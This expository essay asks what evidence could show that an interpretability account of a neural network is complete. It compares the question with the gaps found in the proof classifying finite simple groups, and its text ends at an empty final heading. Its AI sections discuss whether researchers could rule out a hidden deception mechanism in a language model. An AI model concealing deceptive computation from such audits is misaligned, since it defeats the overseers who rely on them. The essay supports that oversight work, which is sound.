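# What it would take to prove that an interpretability account of a neural network is complete

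## What it means to claim that every mechanism has been found

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability explain the behaviour of trained neural networks by describing the computations inside them. Most findings concern one part of one network, where a researcher identifies some components and shows that together they produce a certain behaviour. A completeness claim is the stronger claim that a description leaves out no mechanism within a stated scope. Some arguments for the safety of AI systems need such claims. Mathematicians have made, repaired and occasionally withdrawn claims of the same form for decades, and their record offers a comparison for this much younger field.

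### Networks, mechanisms and accounts

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed coefficients (the weights), adds the products, and applies a simple non-linear rule to the sum. The results are the layer's activations, which feed into the next layer. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the layers add their results to a shared running total called the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the total at any depth is therefore a sum of separate contributions, which researchers can study one at a time.

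Developers design a training process that adjusts a neural network's weights until the network does well on its examples. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need not understand what the network has learned, and in almost all cases they do not. They can read every weight and record every activation without knowing what those numbers do in the network. To find out, researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test the hypotheses. Sharkey and colleagues hold that people understand a network's decisions when they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

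A mechanism is a part of a network's computation that a person can describe and that causes some of the network's behaviour. An account is a written description of the mechanisms in a network, or of those behind one behaviour. Many accounts describe a circuit, which is a subset of components and connections that supposedly produces a given behaviour. An account's residual is whatever it fails to explain. The scope of a completeness claim is the model version, inputs, behaviours and kinds of mechanism it covers. An account may be complete for one scope and badly incomplete for a wider one.

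The definition of a mechanism includes the word "causes" because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates information that an observer can read off a network's activations from information that the network uses; finding the first kind is not evidence of a mechanism. Researchers usually test for use by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with a neutral value and observing what changes. But after they ablate an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text), later components sometimes compensate for the loss, to a degree that varies from input to input. A component may therefore belong to a mechanism even if removing it changes nothing, either because other components compensated or because none of the tested inputs required it.

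### One example, or an argument about everything

Suppose a team reports that it has found a mechanism for deception in a language model. To support the report, the team needs only one well-supported example, in which it exhibits a set of components and shows what they do. Even this can be hard. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the reissue of a 2024 study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes internal patterns of activity related to deception and power-seeking, but warns that their mere existence should not change anyone's view of how dangerous the model is. What matters is when the patterns become active.

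A report that a model contains no mechanism for deception is a claim about every mechanism in scope, whereas a report that it contains one requires only a single example. One counterexample refutes the universal claim, but no number of harmless mechanisms establishes it unless there is also reason to think that none remain unexamined. Understanding one mechanism does not show this. For example, researchers have found a direction in a language model's activations that they can use to push the model towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that other, unidentified structures relevant to refusal may exist alongside it.

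In his essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asks how researchers would know that they had not missed a deception circuit, and whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. One reader proposed that, with 99.9% of a model understood, people could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. The objection in the same discussion was that current reconstructions of a network's activity can contain information that their labels don't describe, for instance in the exact sizes of the activations, so the "understood" part might still include the unwanted computation. The proposal also doesn't specify what the percentage measures. A mechanism that acts only on rare inputs could pose most of the danger while accounting for a minute share of average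 behaviour.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. If a safety case depends on the absence of a dangerous mechanism, it depends on a completeness claim.

### The plan to enumerate features

The goal of fully describing a neural network is older than the proposal to use such a description to support statements about all of the network's behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. The proposal comes mainly from two texts by the AI company Anthropic.

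*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) uses small artificial networks to explain why single neurons are often hard to interpret. In one well-known vision model, for example, the same neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The explanation relies on features, which are patterns of activity that researchers take to stand for one concept each. If every feature had its own neuron, a list of the neurons would also be a list of the features. But because most features are rarely active, a network can represent more features than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each feature, with some interference between features. This is called superposition, and it means that a list of the network's neurons is not a list of its features.

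Elhage and colleagues cared about the broken correspondence because an intact one would let researchers identify every feature. They would then have a universal quantifier over the basic units of the network's computation, meaning they could make a statement about all features and check it item by item. The paper presents this as a significant step towards showing that certain types of circuit do not exist, and as a tool against dangers that nobody has thought to look for. A footnote adds that it would be more useful to show that no "deceptive behavior" feature takes part in certain specified circuits than to show that no such feature exists, since a model that represents the world will presumably represent bad conduct too.

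Listing features is more practical than searching the activations directly. A layer of 512 neurons, even if each could only be on or off, has 2^512 possible states, roughly a 1 followed by 154 zeros. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, saw no way to search or enumerate such a space without first splitting it into independent parts. They attempted this on a small language model with a 512-neuron layer, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activity as a sum of a few features from a dictionary. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features and studied in detail one with 4,096, few enough for a person to go through. However, the researchers chose the length of the dictionary, and *Toy Models of Superposition* had already pointed out that once features no longer match neurons, it is hard to know how many there are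 to list. Researchers also disagree about whether a definite list exists at all, and Smith (2024) doubts it in *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*.

The second text, Olah's informal note *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), started from the kind of claim that safety seems to require, such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning normally measures average performance over a distribution of inputs, but the worry about a dangerous model concerns its worst case, possibly on inputs unlike any in the tests. Olah suggested that a complete set of features might give researchers something to enumerate over, and so a way to cover all of a model's behaviour "in some sense". He called the idea vague and highly speculative, and said it depended on solving superposition and scaling the methods to large models.

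The plan has since lost some support. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team at Google DeepMind had stopped pursuing complete understanding and turned to work that it can test against concrete safety goals on current models. Barez and colleagues list complete mechanistic understanding as one of six current research orientations, and describe mechanistic analysis as resource-intensive and often incomplete.

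### Three senses of "complete"

One problem with completeness claims is that "complete" can mean at least three things. An account has behavioural completeness if it reproduces everything the network does on a stated set of inputs. It has component completeness if it assigns a role to every component, or every weight. It supports an exclusion claim if it shows that the network has no mechanism of a named dangerous kind, whatever the input.

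Researchers mostly measure completeness in the behavioural sense. They commonly define a capability by a dataset of queries and count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on them. Barez and colleagues propose completeness as one of five dimensions for judging interpretability results, and for circuits they measure it by how much behaviour the circuit covers and how well it recovers that behaviour. These measures are sensible, but they imply little about exclusion, as a network with just two neurons can show.

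The network comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, and it computes the absolute value of a number. It uses a rule called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The positive-side neuron computes ReLU(x), the negative-side neuron computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum. Suppose x is the change in the value of an investment, the output goes into a report to the client, and the dangerous kind of mechanism is one that reports a loss as a gain. An auditor tests the network on gains from 0 to 100. In her account, the positive-side neuron passes the input on, and the output copies it.

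| Input | Positive-side neuron | Negative-side neuron | Network's output | Account's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The account is exactly right on every input she tried, and ablation supports it. Setting the positive-side neuron to zero makes the output zero, while setting the negative-side neuron to zero changes nothing, because it was already zero on her inputs. The account is therefore behaviourally complete for gains, with no residual. It fails as an exclusion claim, though, because the network reports a loss of 2 as a gain of 2.

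The account also lacks component completeness because it omits the weights into and out of the negative-side neuron. In this network, examining those weights reveals the missing mechanism, but checking each component is less reliable in larger networks. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compute absolute values for 100 features with only 40 neurons, and found many neurons with a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for one or more secondary features. The strongest activations of such a neuron nearly all come from the primary feature. A researcher who labels neurons by their strongest activations could therefore give every neuron a role and still miss what many of them do at lower activations.

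Ruling something out does not always require a full account, though. For example, we can prove that the toy network never outputs a negative number without knowing what either neuron is for. The output is a plain sum of two ReLU values, and ReLU never yields a negative number, so the claim holds for every x. This proof relies on an exact definition of "negative", and "deceptive" does not yet have one. Olah thought that the relevant failures might be only the "deliberate" ones, but added that it was very unclear how to capture this formally.

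### Lists, proofs and weaker grounds

A list of mechanisms can be complete before anyone has proved that it is. Suppose a second auditor tries the toy network on a few positive and negative numbers and writes down two mechanisms, one for each neuron. Her list is complete, but so far her only evidence is that she hasn't found a third mechanism. To prove it, she needs two facts. The weights show that the input reaches the output only through the two neurons, and every number is either at least zero, in which case the output is x, or below zero, in which case it is −x.

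If someone finds a mechanism missing from the list, the list is incomplete and any supposed proof of its completeness is wrong. A gap in the proof leaves the list unsupported but possibly correct, as happened when a gap was found in the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic finite systems of symmetry.

Proof is the strongest support for a claim that every mechanism has been found, because it covers cases that nobody has tested. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) compared the 20 most active sparse-autoencoder features for a sentence with those for a paraphrase, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical sets). In the worst layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, replacing a single word with a synonym reduced the overlap to 0.27. Another paraphrase might reduce it further, so Ladner and Althoff also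 computed bounds that hold over a whole continuous region of activations around a sentence. At one layer, using autoencoders they had retrained, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 features that the feature stays active throughout the region. The true worst-case overlap lies between the lowest value found by testing paraphrases and the minimum guaranteed by the proof. The proof covers only the chosen region, and the method does not yet scale to a whole language model.

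Statistical evidence is much easier to get. If a network fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so after a million tests without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the network fails on fewer than about three inputs in a million. A system that answers a billion queries a day could still fail about 3,000 times daily. More seriously, the calculation assumes that the tests and the later inputs come from the same distribution. The first auditor could have run a million tests on gains without learning anything about losses.

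Expert consensus is a weaker basis for the claim and harder to assess. It means that competent people have looked with the tools they had and agree that nothing is left to find. Their agreement deserves some weight if they worked independently and used different methods, because one of them would probably have found a missing mechanism. It is much less informative if they share a blind spot, as ten auditors would if they had all tested the toy network only on gains. Interpretability researchers share assumptions that could create such a blind spot. Barez and colleagues note that the field's core hypotheses about how networks represent information still lack rigorous proof, although they shape the choice of methods. Even a claim supported by a proof depends partly on agreement, since people have to accept that the proof's formal condition captures the danger they had in mind.

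## The classification of finite simple groups and the gap behind its announced completion

The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that gives a complete list of the finite systems of symmetry that do not break into smaller ones. Daniel Gorenstein, the mathematician who coordinated the last stage of the work, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one of its main cases was still unfinished. A full proof of that case appeared only in 2004, and it did not change the list.

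### The theorem

A group is a set of operations in which any two combine into another in the set and each has one that undoes it. For example, an equilateral triangle has six symmetries: three rotations (by 0, 120 and 240 degrees) and three reflections. This group breaks into two smaller ones. The rotations form one group. If we ignore rotations, the symmetries differ only in whether they turn the triangle over, which gives a second group with two operations. The group can be broken up this way because the rotations are a normal subgroup: turning the triangle over, rotating it and turning it back always gives a rotation. A group is simple if its only normal subgroups are the whole group and the one containing just the "do nothing" operation.

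The triangle's three rotations form a simple group, because the size of a subgroup must divide the size of the group, and 3 is prime. The smallest simple group in which the order of operations matters has 60 elements and consists of the rotations of an icosahedron, the regular solid with twenty faces. The next smallest has 168 elements.

Solomon, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, a 2018 progress report by one of the contributors to the proof, compares breaking up a group to factoring a whole number into primes. The comparison only goes so far. The six rotations of a hexagon also break into pieces of size 3 and 2, but they form a different group from the symmetries of the triangle. There are billions of groups with 1,024 elements, and every one of them breaks into ten copies of the same two-element group. The theorem's scope is therefore the pieces, not all the ways of assembling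 them. It says that every finite simple group is one of the following:

- a cyclic group of prime order, like the rotations of the triangle;
- an alternating group, which consists of the rearrangements of five or more objects that an even number of swaps can produce (with five objects, this is the icosahedron's group again);
- a member of one of sixteen infinite families of Lie type, most easily pictured as groups of matrices with entries from a finite number system;
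- one of 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family.

Émile Mathieu discovered the first five sporadic groups in the nineteenth century, and other mathematicians found the remaining 21 between 1965 and 1975. The 26 groups range in size from 7,920 elements to about 8 × 10^53 for the Monster. Some authors count 27 because they also classify as sporadic one group that doesn't quite fit in its Lie family. The full list of finite simple groups is the same under either count.

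### How the proof covers groups that nobody has seen

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that some finite simple groups are missing from the list, and let G be the smallest of them. Every simple group smaller than G is then on the list, so any smaller group inside G breaks into known pieces. The proof must then show that a simple group whose smaller subgroups all break up this way is itself on the list, so G cannot exist.

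The proof needs an element of G to start from. In a 255-page proof of the odd order theorem in 1963, Walter Feit and John Thompson showed that every finite simple group, apart from the cyclic ones of prime order, has an even number of elements. It follows that G contains an involution, an element other than "do nothing" that undoes itself. Each element can be paired with the one that undoes it. "Do nothing" is its own partner, so if the total is even, at least one other element must be too.

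The next step uses the involution's centralizer, the set of all elements that commute with it. In the icosahedron's group the involutions are the 15 half-turns. Only four elements commute with a given half-turn: "do nothing", the half-turn itself, and the half-turns about the two axes at right angles to it. No other simple group has an involution with a centralizer like this. If the centralizer has the same structure as the group of eight symmetries of a square, the simple group must be one of two, with 168 and 360 elements. Richard Brauer proposed in 1954 that mathematicians should classify simple groups by working out which ones a given centralizer allows. He and K. A. Fowler showed that each centralizer allows only finitely many.

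The centralizer must be smaller than G, because otherwise the involution and "do nothing" would form a normal subgroup. Its simple pieces are therefore on the list. The remaining task is to determine which centralizers can occur in a simple group and, for each one, to find every simple group that has it.

This search can also reveal that the list is too short. *Big mathematics*, a 2026 article by Remmert and Waldecker on the history of the classification, recounts how Zvonimir Janko's investigation of a centralizer built from a two-element group and the 60-element alternating group led him in 1965 to a simple group with 175,560 elements that was on nobody's list. A case is finished only when every possibility in it has turned out to be either contradictory or a group that exists, so an unfinished case could still contain a simple group missing from the list.

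### Where the quasithin case sits

Centralizers vary too much for one argument to deal with all of them, so the proof divides the possibilities for G into four boxes. Solomon explains the labels through the groups of Lie type. "Odd" and "even" refer to the number of elements in the number system, and "small" and "large" roughly to the size of the matrices. Typical members are:

| | Small | Large |
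|---|---|---|
| **Odd** | 2 × 2 matrices over a system of 11 numbers | 6 × 6 matrices over a system of 11 numbers |
| **Even** | 3 × 3 matrices over a system of 8 numbers | 6 × 6 matrices over a system of 4 numbers |

But an unknown group might not consist of matrices. If the boxes were defined by the features of known groups, a new kind of group could fall outside all four, so the definitions must assume nothing about G except that it is simple. Solomon calls this a much more serious problem than fitting in the alternating and sporadic groups.

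The definitions that solve this problem use 2-local subgroups. A 2-local subgroup of G consists of all the elements of G that carry a particular subgroup to itself, where that subgroup's size is a power of two greater than one. Roughly speaking, G is of even type if every 2-local subgroup has a normal subgroup of power-of-two size that contains every element of the 2-local subgroup commuting with all of the normal subgroup. Any other G is of odd type. Thompson introduced a number, e(G), to separate small groups of even type from large ones. It is the largest number of independent commuting elements of the same odd prime order that fit inside a single 2-local subgroup. If e(G) is at most 2, the group is small and is called quasithin. For example, no 2-local subgroup of a quasithin group contains three independent commuting elements of order three, which would generate a subgroup of size 27.

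The classification divides simple groups by whether they are of even type and whether e(G) is at most 2, so every group belongs to some category. A list of the kinds of mechanism in a neural network would also need categories that cover every possibility before it could support a claim about mechanisms that nobody has described. Such categories are easy to define, since "everything else" can be one of them, but the classification needs thousands of pages to show what each category contains.

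About half of the proof uses a refinement of Brauer's method. Solomon (1995), in *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification*, describes it as a procedure that uses its own earlier results. The researchers show that some centralizer in G contains a large component, which is either a simple group or a slightly enlarged copy of one. Since G is the smallest missing group, the component is already known. For each known component, they then determine every simple group that could have it in a centralizer. For large groups of even type, involutions don't have suitable centralizers, so the researchers use elements of an odd prime order instead.

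Neither of these methods works for quasithin groups. They are of even type, so involutions are of little help, and they are too small for the switch to an odd prime to work. If one of the 2-local subgroups containing a given largest subgroup of power-of-two size contains all the others, an earlier theorem identifies G. Otherwise, two such subgroups generate G, and the researchers reconstruct a geometry from how the two overlap. They conclude that G belongs to a Lie family or to a short list of exceptions. According to the preface to the eventual proof, reproduced in MacTutor's *Michael Aschbacher's Books*, this case makes up roughly one fourth of the classification.

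### From the 1972 programme to the 1983 announcement

In Chicago in June 1972, Gorenstein presented a sixteen-step programme for completing the classification. For each part of the case division, he explained what existing papers covered, where he had an idea of how to proceed, and where he expected trouble. Participants told Remmert and Waldecker that the plan looked good but completely unrealistic. According to Solomon, no other leading group theorist in 1972 believed that the classification would be finished in the twentieth century.

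Four years later almost all of them thought the problem was practically solved. Michael Aschbacher had settled several of the hardest questions in quick succession. In 1976 Franz Timmesfeld announced a major advance on a class that includes 16 of the 26 sporadic groups, which made it seem unlikely that many more remained to be found. In June of that year Jon Alperin wrote to Feit of his feeling "that the ball game is over". By the time of a conference in Duluth that year, individuals and pairs of researchers had claimed all the major remaining pieces, with Geoffrey Mason taking the quasithin groups.

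Mason announced in about 1980 that he had classified the quasithin groups. Aschbacher wrote in *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (1980) that the whole classification "was completed sometime during the summer of 1980", with at least a thousand pages still to appear in print. Gorenstein announced its completion in 1983. He and his collaborators Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon later estimated that the proof took up 10,000 to 15,000 journal pages, in some 500 articles by more than 100 mathematicians.

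In about 1980, Arthur Reifart reviewed a survey by Aschbacher and expected the classification to be finished very soon, but added that "nobody will be too surprised if one or more groups are missing". He called the remark provocative and thought the survey implied the same view. If he was right, some specialists at the time expected a completed proof but also thought it quite possible that the list of groups was incomplete.

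### Who knew about the gap, and what they said

By 1983, all the major theorems behind the classification had been published except Mason's. His was a typescript of about 800 pages that he had sent out slowly, one section at a time, and only a few people had a copy. According to Solomon, nobody noticed until 1989 that it left certain small subcases untreated. Aschbacher wrote an argument for those subcases and distributed it in 1992, also as a typescript.

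Aschbacher's 1992 repair did not settle the matter. In *Quasithin Groups*, Aschbacher (1998) explained that the repair began where Mason's manuscript ended and assumed the results Mason said he had proved. Aschbacher had read the manuscript only superficially, but lemmas seemed to be missing even from the part it was supposed to cover. He did believe that Mason had seriously addressed the problem and could have produced a proof with enough work.

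Gorenstein may have recognised the problem earlier than most. In 1983 he published the first volume of a planned outline of the whole proof, covering the odd side, but he never wrote the second. Aschbacher and others finished the outline in 2011 and explained in their preface that Gorenstein had stopped partly because the quasithin part remained incomplete. They do not say when he stopped for this reason, and he may have known only that there was no finished paper to summarise, not that there were mathematical errors.

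Specialists acknowledged the gap in print once they had found it. Solomon described it in 1995 in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, a magazine for mathematicians in all fields. But the article first introduces the classification as the combined result of a vast literature and states the theorem without qualification. It discloses several pages later that a main component of the proof had never been submitted for publication. Solomon (2001), in *A brief history of the classification of the finite simple groups*, still cited Mason's contribution as an unpublished typescript.

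### The repairs of 2004 and 2008

Aschbacher eventually gave up on completing the manuscript. According to a second paper entitled *Quasithin Groups* (1998), he and Stephen Smith began work on a new and more general classification in January 1996. They published it in 2004 in two volumes totaling 1,221 pages. Their theorem covers a larger class of groups than Mason's, and its proof does not use his arguments. Thompson read large portions of both volumes, and a team of referees checked the second. Aschbacher and Smith said their result was the first proof that every group in the class is a known simple group, and that it closed a gap that had existed for over twenty years. Solomon, who reviewed the volumes, called Gorenstein's 1983 announcement "somewhat premature".

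In a 2004 status report, excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher wrote that group theorists had found several gaps in the original proof over the previous twenty years and closed most of them quickly, and that only the quasithin gap had caused serious difficulty. The publisher of the new volumes went further and called it the last remaining gap.

Four years later there was another gap, which went back to a 1960s calculation about M22, one of Mathieu's sporadic groups, which has 443,520 elements. The components that appear in centralizers can be enlarged copies of simple groups, known as covers, and each cover needs its own treatment. A number called the Schur multiplier determines which covers exist. N. Burgoyne and Paul Fong published a value of 3 for M22 in 1966 and corrected it to 6 in 1968. That value was also wrong, and Pierre Mazet established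 the correct one, 12, in 1979.

A multiplier of 6 allows M22 to have covers enlarged by factors of 2, 3 and 6. A multiplier of 12 adds the factors 4 and 12. Anyone who relied on the value of 6 would therefore have examined too few components, with no sign that any were missing. *Finite groups with a standard component isomorphic to M₂₂* (Finkelstein, 1977) dealt with M22 itself, but the proof skipped a case involving its covers. *Finite groups having a standard component L of type M₁₂ or M₂₂* (Koichiro Harada and Solomon, 2008) supplied the missing case, which added no new group to the list.

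This gap was much smaller than the quasithin one, but more worrying in one respect. Everyone who knew the case division knew that Mason was responsible for the quasithin case, so they could ask whether he had finished. The covers of M22 were missing from the list of cases, so confirming that each listed case had a proof could not have revealed the omission. Someone had to recheck the list itself, or notice that a correction published in 1979 affected an argument elsewhere, and this took nearly thirty years.

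### Why the gap lasted

Part of the explanation is the quantity of work. Solomon recalls that between 1960 and 1975 individuals and seminar groups made serious efforts to read most of the papers, many of them 200 pages long. Then at least 3,000 pages of dense preprints appeared between 1976 and 1980, more than the community could absorb. He considers Mason's typescript the extreme case among the poorly digested manuscripts of those years. Some published journal articles also cited papers that never appeared.

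Readers in the 1960s had good reason to trust one another's results, because other people were checking them. They seem to have extended the same trust to the results of the late 1970s, when there was much less checking. These results often came from the same mathematicians, whose earlier record was good. But that record was for work that colleagues had read closely, so it was weaker evidence about the reliability of an 800-page draft that few people owned.

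The way the group theorists divided the work also made the gap harder to find. Remmert and Waldecker describe Gorenstein as the authority the community trusted to assign tasks and track progress, and they doubt that people could ever have been sure they were finished without his programme. A young mathematician could contribute to one case without mastering the rest, but many cases were left to a single person. A reviewer at the time estimated that perhaps one hundred people really understood the project, and presumably fewer were qualified to judge a particular case. Once Mason had announced his result, other specialists had little reason to spend years on the same groups.

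Mason abandoned an almost complete paper because he thought the amalgam method was superior to his own and, according to Solomon, believed that a new proof using it was inevitable in the near future. David Goldschmidt had introduced this method, which studies how two subgroups fit together along their common part. Goldschmidt, Gernot Stroth and Bernd Stellmacher did produce fine papers with it, but in 1995 there was still no new proof of the whole quasithin case. By 1998 Mason was working on Moonshine, the study of unexpected links between the Monster and other parts of mathematics, and had no interest in returning to the manuscript.

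His decision was reasonable for him, since a paper that others will soon supersede does little for its author, but it hurt everyone who relied on the theorem. Other specialists were moving on as well. In a review from the late 1980s, Smith insisted that the field was not dead, but the vigorous activity he pointed to was in neighbouring subjects such as representation theory. Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon had begun rewriting the proof in 1982, but they left the quasithin case until late, and in 1995 it was the least developed part of their project.

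### The defence that the list never changed

A defender of the experts can point out that they were right when they said in the early 1980s that the list was complete. Neither the quasithin volumes of 2004 nor the repair of 2008 added a group to it. On this view, the gap was a defect in the written proof, and the specialists' judgement was more reliable than their documentation.

The outcome alone cannot show that the judgement was sound, because a guess can also be correct. The defence has to rest on what people knew in 1983, and some of that evidence was good. Mason had worked through most of the quasithin case without finding a new group. Undiscovered groups also tend to leave traces in this kind of analysis. Mathematicians predicted several sporadic groups years before proving that they existed, including the Monster, which they predicted in 1973 and constructed in 1980. An unknown quasithin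 group would probably have appeared in Mason's calculations as a configuration that did not lead to a contradiction, unless it lay in one of the subcases he had left out.

The lack of new sporadic groups was weaker evidence that the list was complete than it may have seemed. In 1983, nobody had found one for eight years, but roughly ninety years had passed between Mathieu's discoveries and Janko's in 1965, and twenty more groups followed Janko's within a decade. Unlike in that earlier gap, people were now searching systematically, case by case. The strength of the evidence therefore depended on how thoroughly they had searched each case, and the thoroughness of the quasithin search was in doubt.

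Successful applications of the theorem also did little to test it. Aschbacher noted in 2004 that virtually none of the major problems in finite group theory from before 1980 remained open, and that the classification had helped to solve problems in many other branches of mathematics. In a typical application, a mathematician reduces a question about all finite groups to one about simple groups and then checks the groups on the list. A group missing from the list would never be checked, so the result could be false for that group without the calculation revealing it. The proposal in *Toy Models of Superposition* to enumerate a network's features and check a safety property for each has the same weakness, since the check covers only the features on the list.

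The later repairs are better evidence. Each time group theorists closed a gap, they examined possibilities that the proof had skipped, any of which could have contained a new group, and they found none. People therefore had more reason to trust the list in 2004 than in 1983. However, the repairs came from the same small community, and often from the same people, so they are not fully independent tests.

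The defence shows that a specialist in 1983 could reasonably have been very confident that no simple group was missing from the list, but it doesn't justify Gorenstein's announcement of a completed proof, because there wasn't one. The gap in the proof turned out to be harmless for mathematicians who only wanted to know which groups exist. It mattered more to anyone who needed assurance that every case had been examined, because about a quarter of the argument rested on a manuscript that hardly anyone had read in full. Aschbacher and Smith later took eight years to do the missing work.

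## The second-generation proof of the classification

In 1981, two years before the announcement that the classification was complete, Gorenstein and his colleague Richard Lyons agreed that someone should rewrite the proof. They wanted one series of books to contain all of it, apart from a short, explicit list of results taken from elsewhere. Solomon joined them in 1982. Gorenstein died in 1992, and Lyons and Solomon have continued with younger co-authors. Mathematicians call their version the second-generation proof, and it is still unfinished.

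### Why they rewrote it

The practical reason for a second proof was that the first was spread across hundreds of journal articles, and no book contained all of it. The articles also reflected what people knew when they wrote them. There was no plan for the whole problem until the 1970s, and new simple groups kept appearing. In a passage that Remmert and Waldecker quote from the first volume, the three authors recall that nobody could state the full theorem precisely during those years. They call the evolution of the proof "somewhat haphazard" and mention duplications and false starts.

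By 1982 the list of finite simple groups had stopped growing, so the second-generation proof could use the same list throughout. The first volume, *The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (1994), sets out the plan in two grids, which give the main cases and the principal milestones within each. Readers can examine the division into cases before they read the long arguments.

### What they changed

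Both generations of the proof suppose that the list of simple groups is incomplete and study the smallest missing group, G. Because G is the smallest, every simple piece of its smaller subgroups is already known. The new series relies on this in the same way throughout. Its list of known groups includes their covers, the enlarged copies behind the M22 omission. Its third volume describes the properties of the known groups.

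The authors may not use the classification itself, however, which rules out many results that other mathematicians have proved since 1983. Solomon notes that a certain statement about groups with commuting elements would be very helpful in one of the unfinished cases. The statement follows from a theorem by Ramón Flores and Richard Foote, but that theorem depends on the classification, so using it would make the argument circular.

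The biggest change is to the boundary between odd and even groups. In the first proof, a group counted as even only if all its 2-local subgroups passed a certain test, so a single failure in a small subgroup made the whole group count as odd. The new definition mainly concerns the centralizers of involutions (Lyons and Solomon 2019, *Update on GLS*). It allows these centralizers to have components from a fixed list, which includes 19 of the sporadic groups. As a result, the Monster and most of the other very large sporadic groups moved from the odd side to the even side.

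Moving the boundary reopened some settled questions. Aschbacher had classified the groups with e(G) = 3 in two papers, but only for groups that were even in the old sense, so the second-generation proof has to extend his results. *Interaction between lights and shadows for the quasithin groups* (Tanaka, 2014) describes how the wider definition also brings in "shadows", groups that are not on the final list but have subgroups very similar to those of a group that is. Each one takes extra work to eliminate. Tanaka doubted that anyone had yet found the best place for the boundary.

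In return, one method now handles most of the large groups on both sides. For example, in the group of 5 × 5 matrices over a number system with an odd number of elements, the centralizer of one involution contains a copy of the 4 × 4 matrices acting on the first four coordinates, and the centralizer of another contains a copy acting on the last four. The copies overlap in the 3 × 3 matrices on the middle coordinates, and together they generate the whole group. The authors look for this kind of overlap inside the unknown group G. When they find it, they show that the overlapping pieces generate a known group, then prove that this group is all of G. On the even side, they follow the same steps with elements of an odd prime order instead of involutions.

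### Ten volumes so far

The authors' web page for the series, *Additional Material for the Book*, lists ten volumes and a file of errata. Six volumes appeared between 1994 and the mid-2000s, two in 2018, one in 2021 and one in 2023. The 2019 plan included two more, mainly about groups in which a single subgroup contains almost all the local information for some prime. In a forum discussion, *The state of finite simple groups*, Wu (2024) estimated the length of the whole series at around 5,000 pages, at most half that of the original articles.

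In 2018 Solomon hoped to finish the second-generation proof by 2023. He had been too optimistic before. In *Afterword to the article “A brief history of the classification”* (2018), he recalls that in 2001 he expected the quasithin theorem to appear that year or the next. The mathematician Serge Lang telephoned to tell him off, saying that nobody can say a theorem will be proved until it has been. The theorem came out in 2004.

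Though unfinished, the series narrows down what kind of group could be missing from the list. According to Lyons and Solomon, the first eight volumes show that the smallest missing group G, if there is one, must be of even type. The quasithin theorem then gives e(G) ≥ 3. Readers can therefore tell fairly exactly what the new proof has yet to exclude, which they could not have learned from Gorenstein's announcement in 1983.

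### The Background Results

The second-generation proof relies on theorems from outside it, called Background Results. The first volume lists them, and a few have been added since. The first on the list is the odd order theorem of Feit and Thompson. Another is the theorem that the pattern of involution centralizers in a sporadic group determines the group. Without it, the proof could show that G resembles the Monster in every respect examined, but not that G is the Monster. The list also includes newer theorems for recognising groups of Lie type from the way their small subgroups fit together. Other mathematicians proved some of these in a project prompted by the work on the second-generation proof.

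A declared list improves on the original literature, in which some articles relied on papers that never appeared. Readers know which outside claims they are accepting and where to find the proofs, but they still have to trust or check those proofs, some of which are very long.

The longest of these is the proof of the quasithin theorem. The 1994 plan included a slightly broader version of the quasithin problem among its cases. Aschbacher and Smith kept to the original problem but extended it to groups that are even in the new sense. After they published their proof in 2004, Lyons and Solomon added the quasithin theorem to the Background Results, and the rest of the broader problem went back into the unfinished case e(G) = 3.

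Reusing the 1,221-page proof was sensible because it avoided repeating the work on the same groups. But those pages also complete the first-generation proof of the classification, so a serious error in them would leave a gap in both generations.

| Part of the classification | Treatment in the new series | What it has in common with the first proof |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with an odd number of elements | Background Result | The whole proof, from 1963 |
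| Quasithin groups | Background Result, added after 2004 | The whole proof, from 2004 |
| Most large groups | Volumes 5, 7 and 8 | Many of the methods, in a new arrangement |
| The "uniqueness case" | Planned for the last volume | The problem, but not the method |

The last row is an exception within the series. Aschbacher first solved the uniqueness case, in which G has a special kind of subgroup for every relevant odd prime. Gernot Stroth's new treatment uses the amalgam method, and *The uniqueness case* states in its abstract that it does not follow Aschbacher's proof.

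### How much a second proof adds

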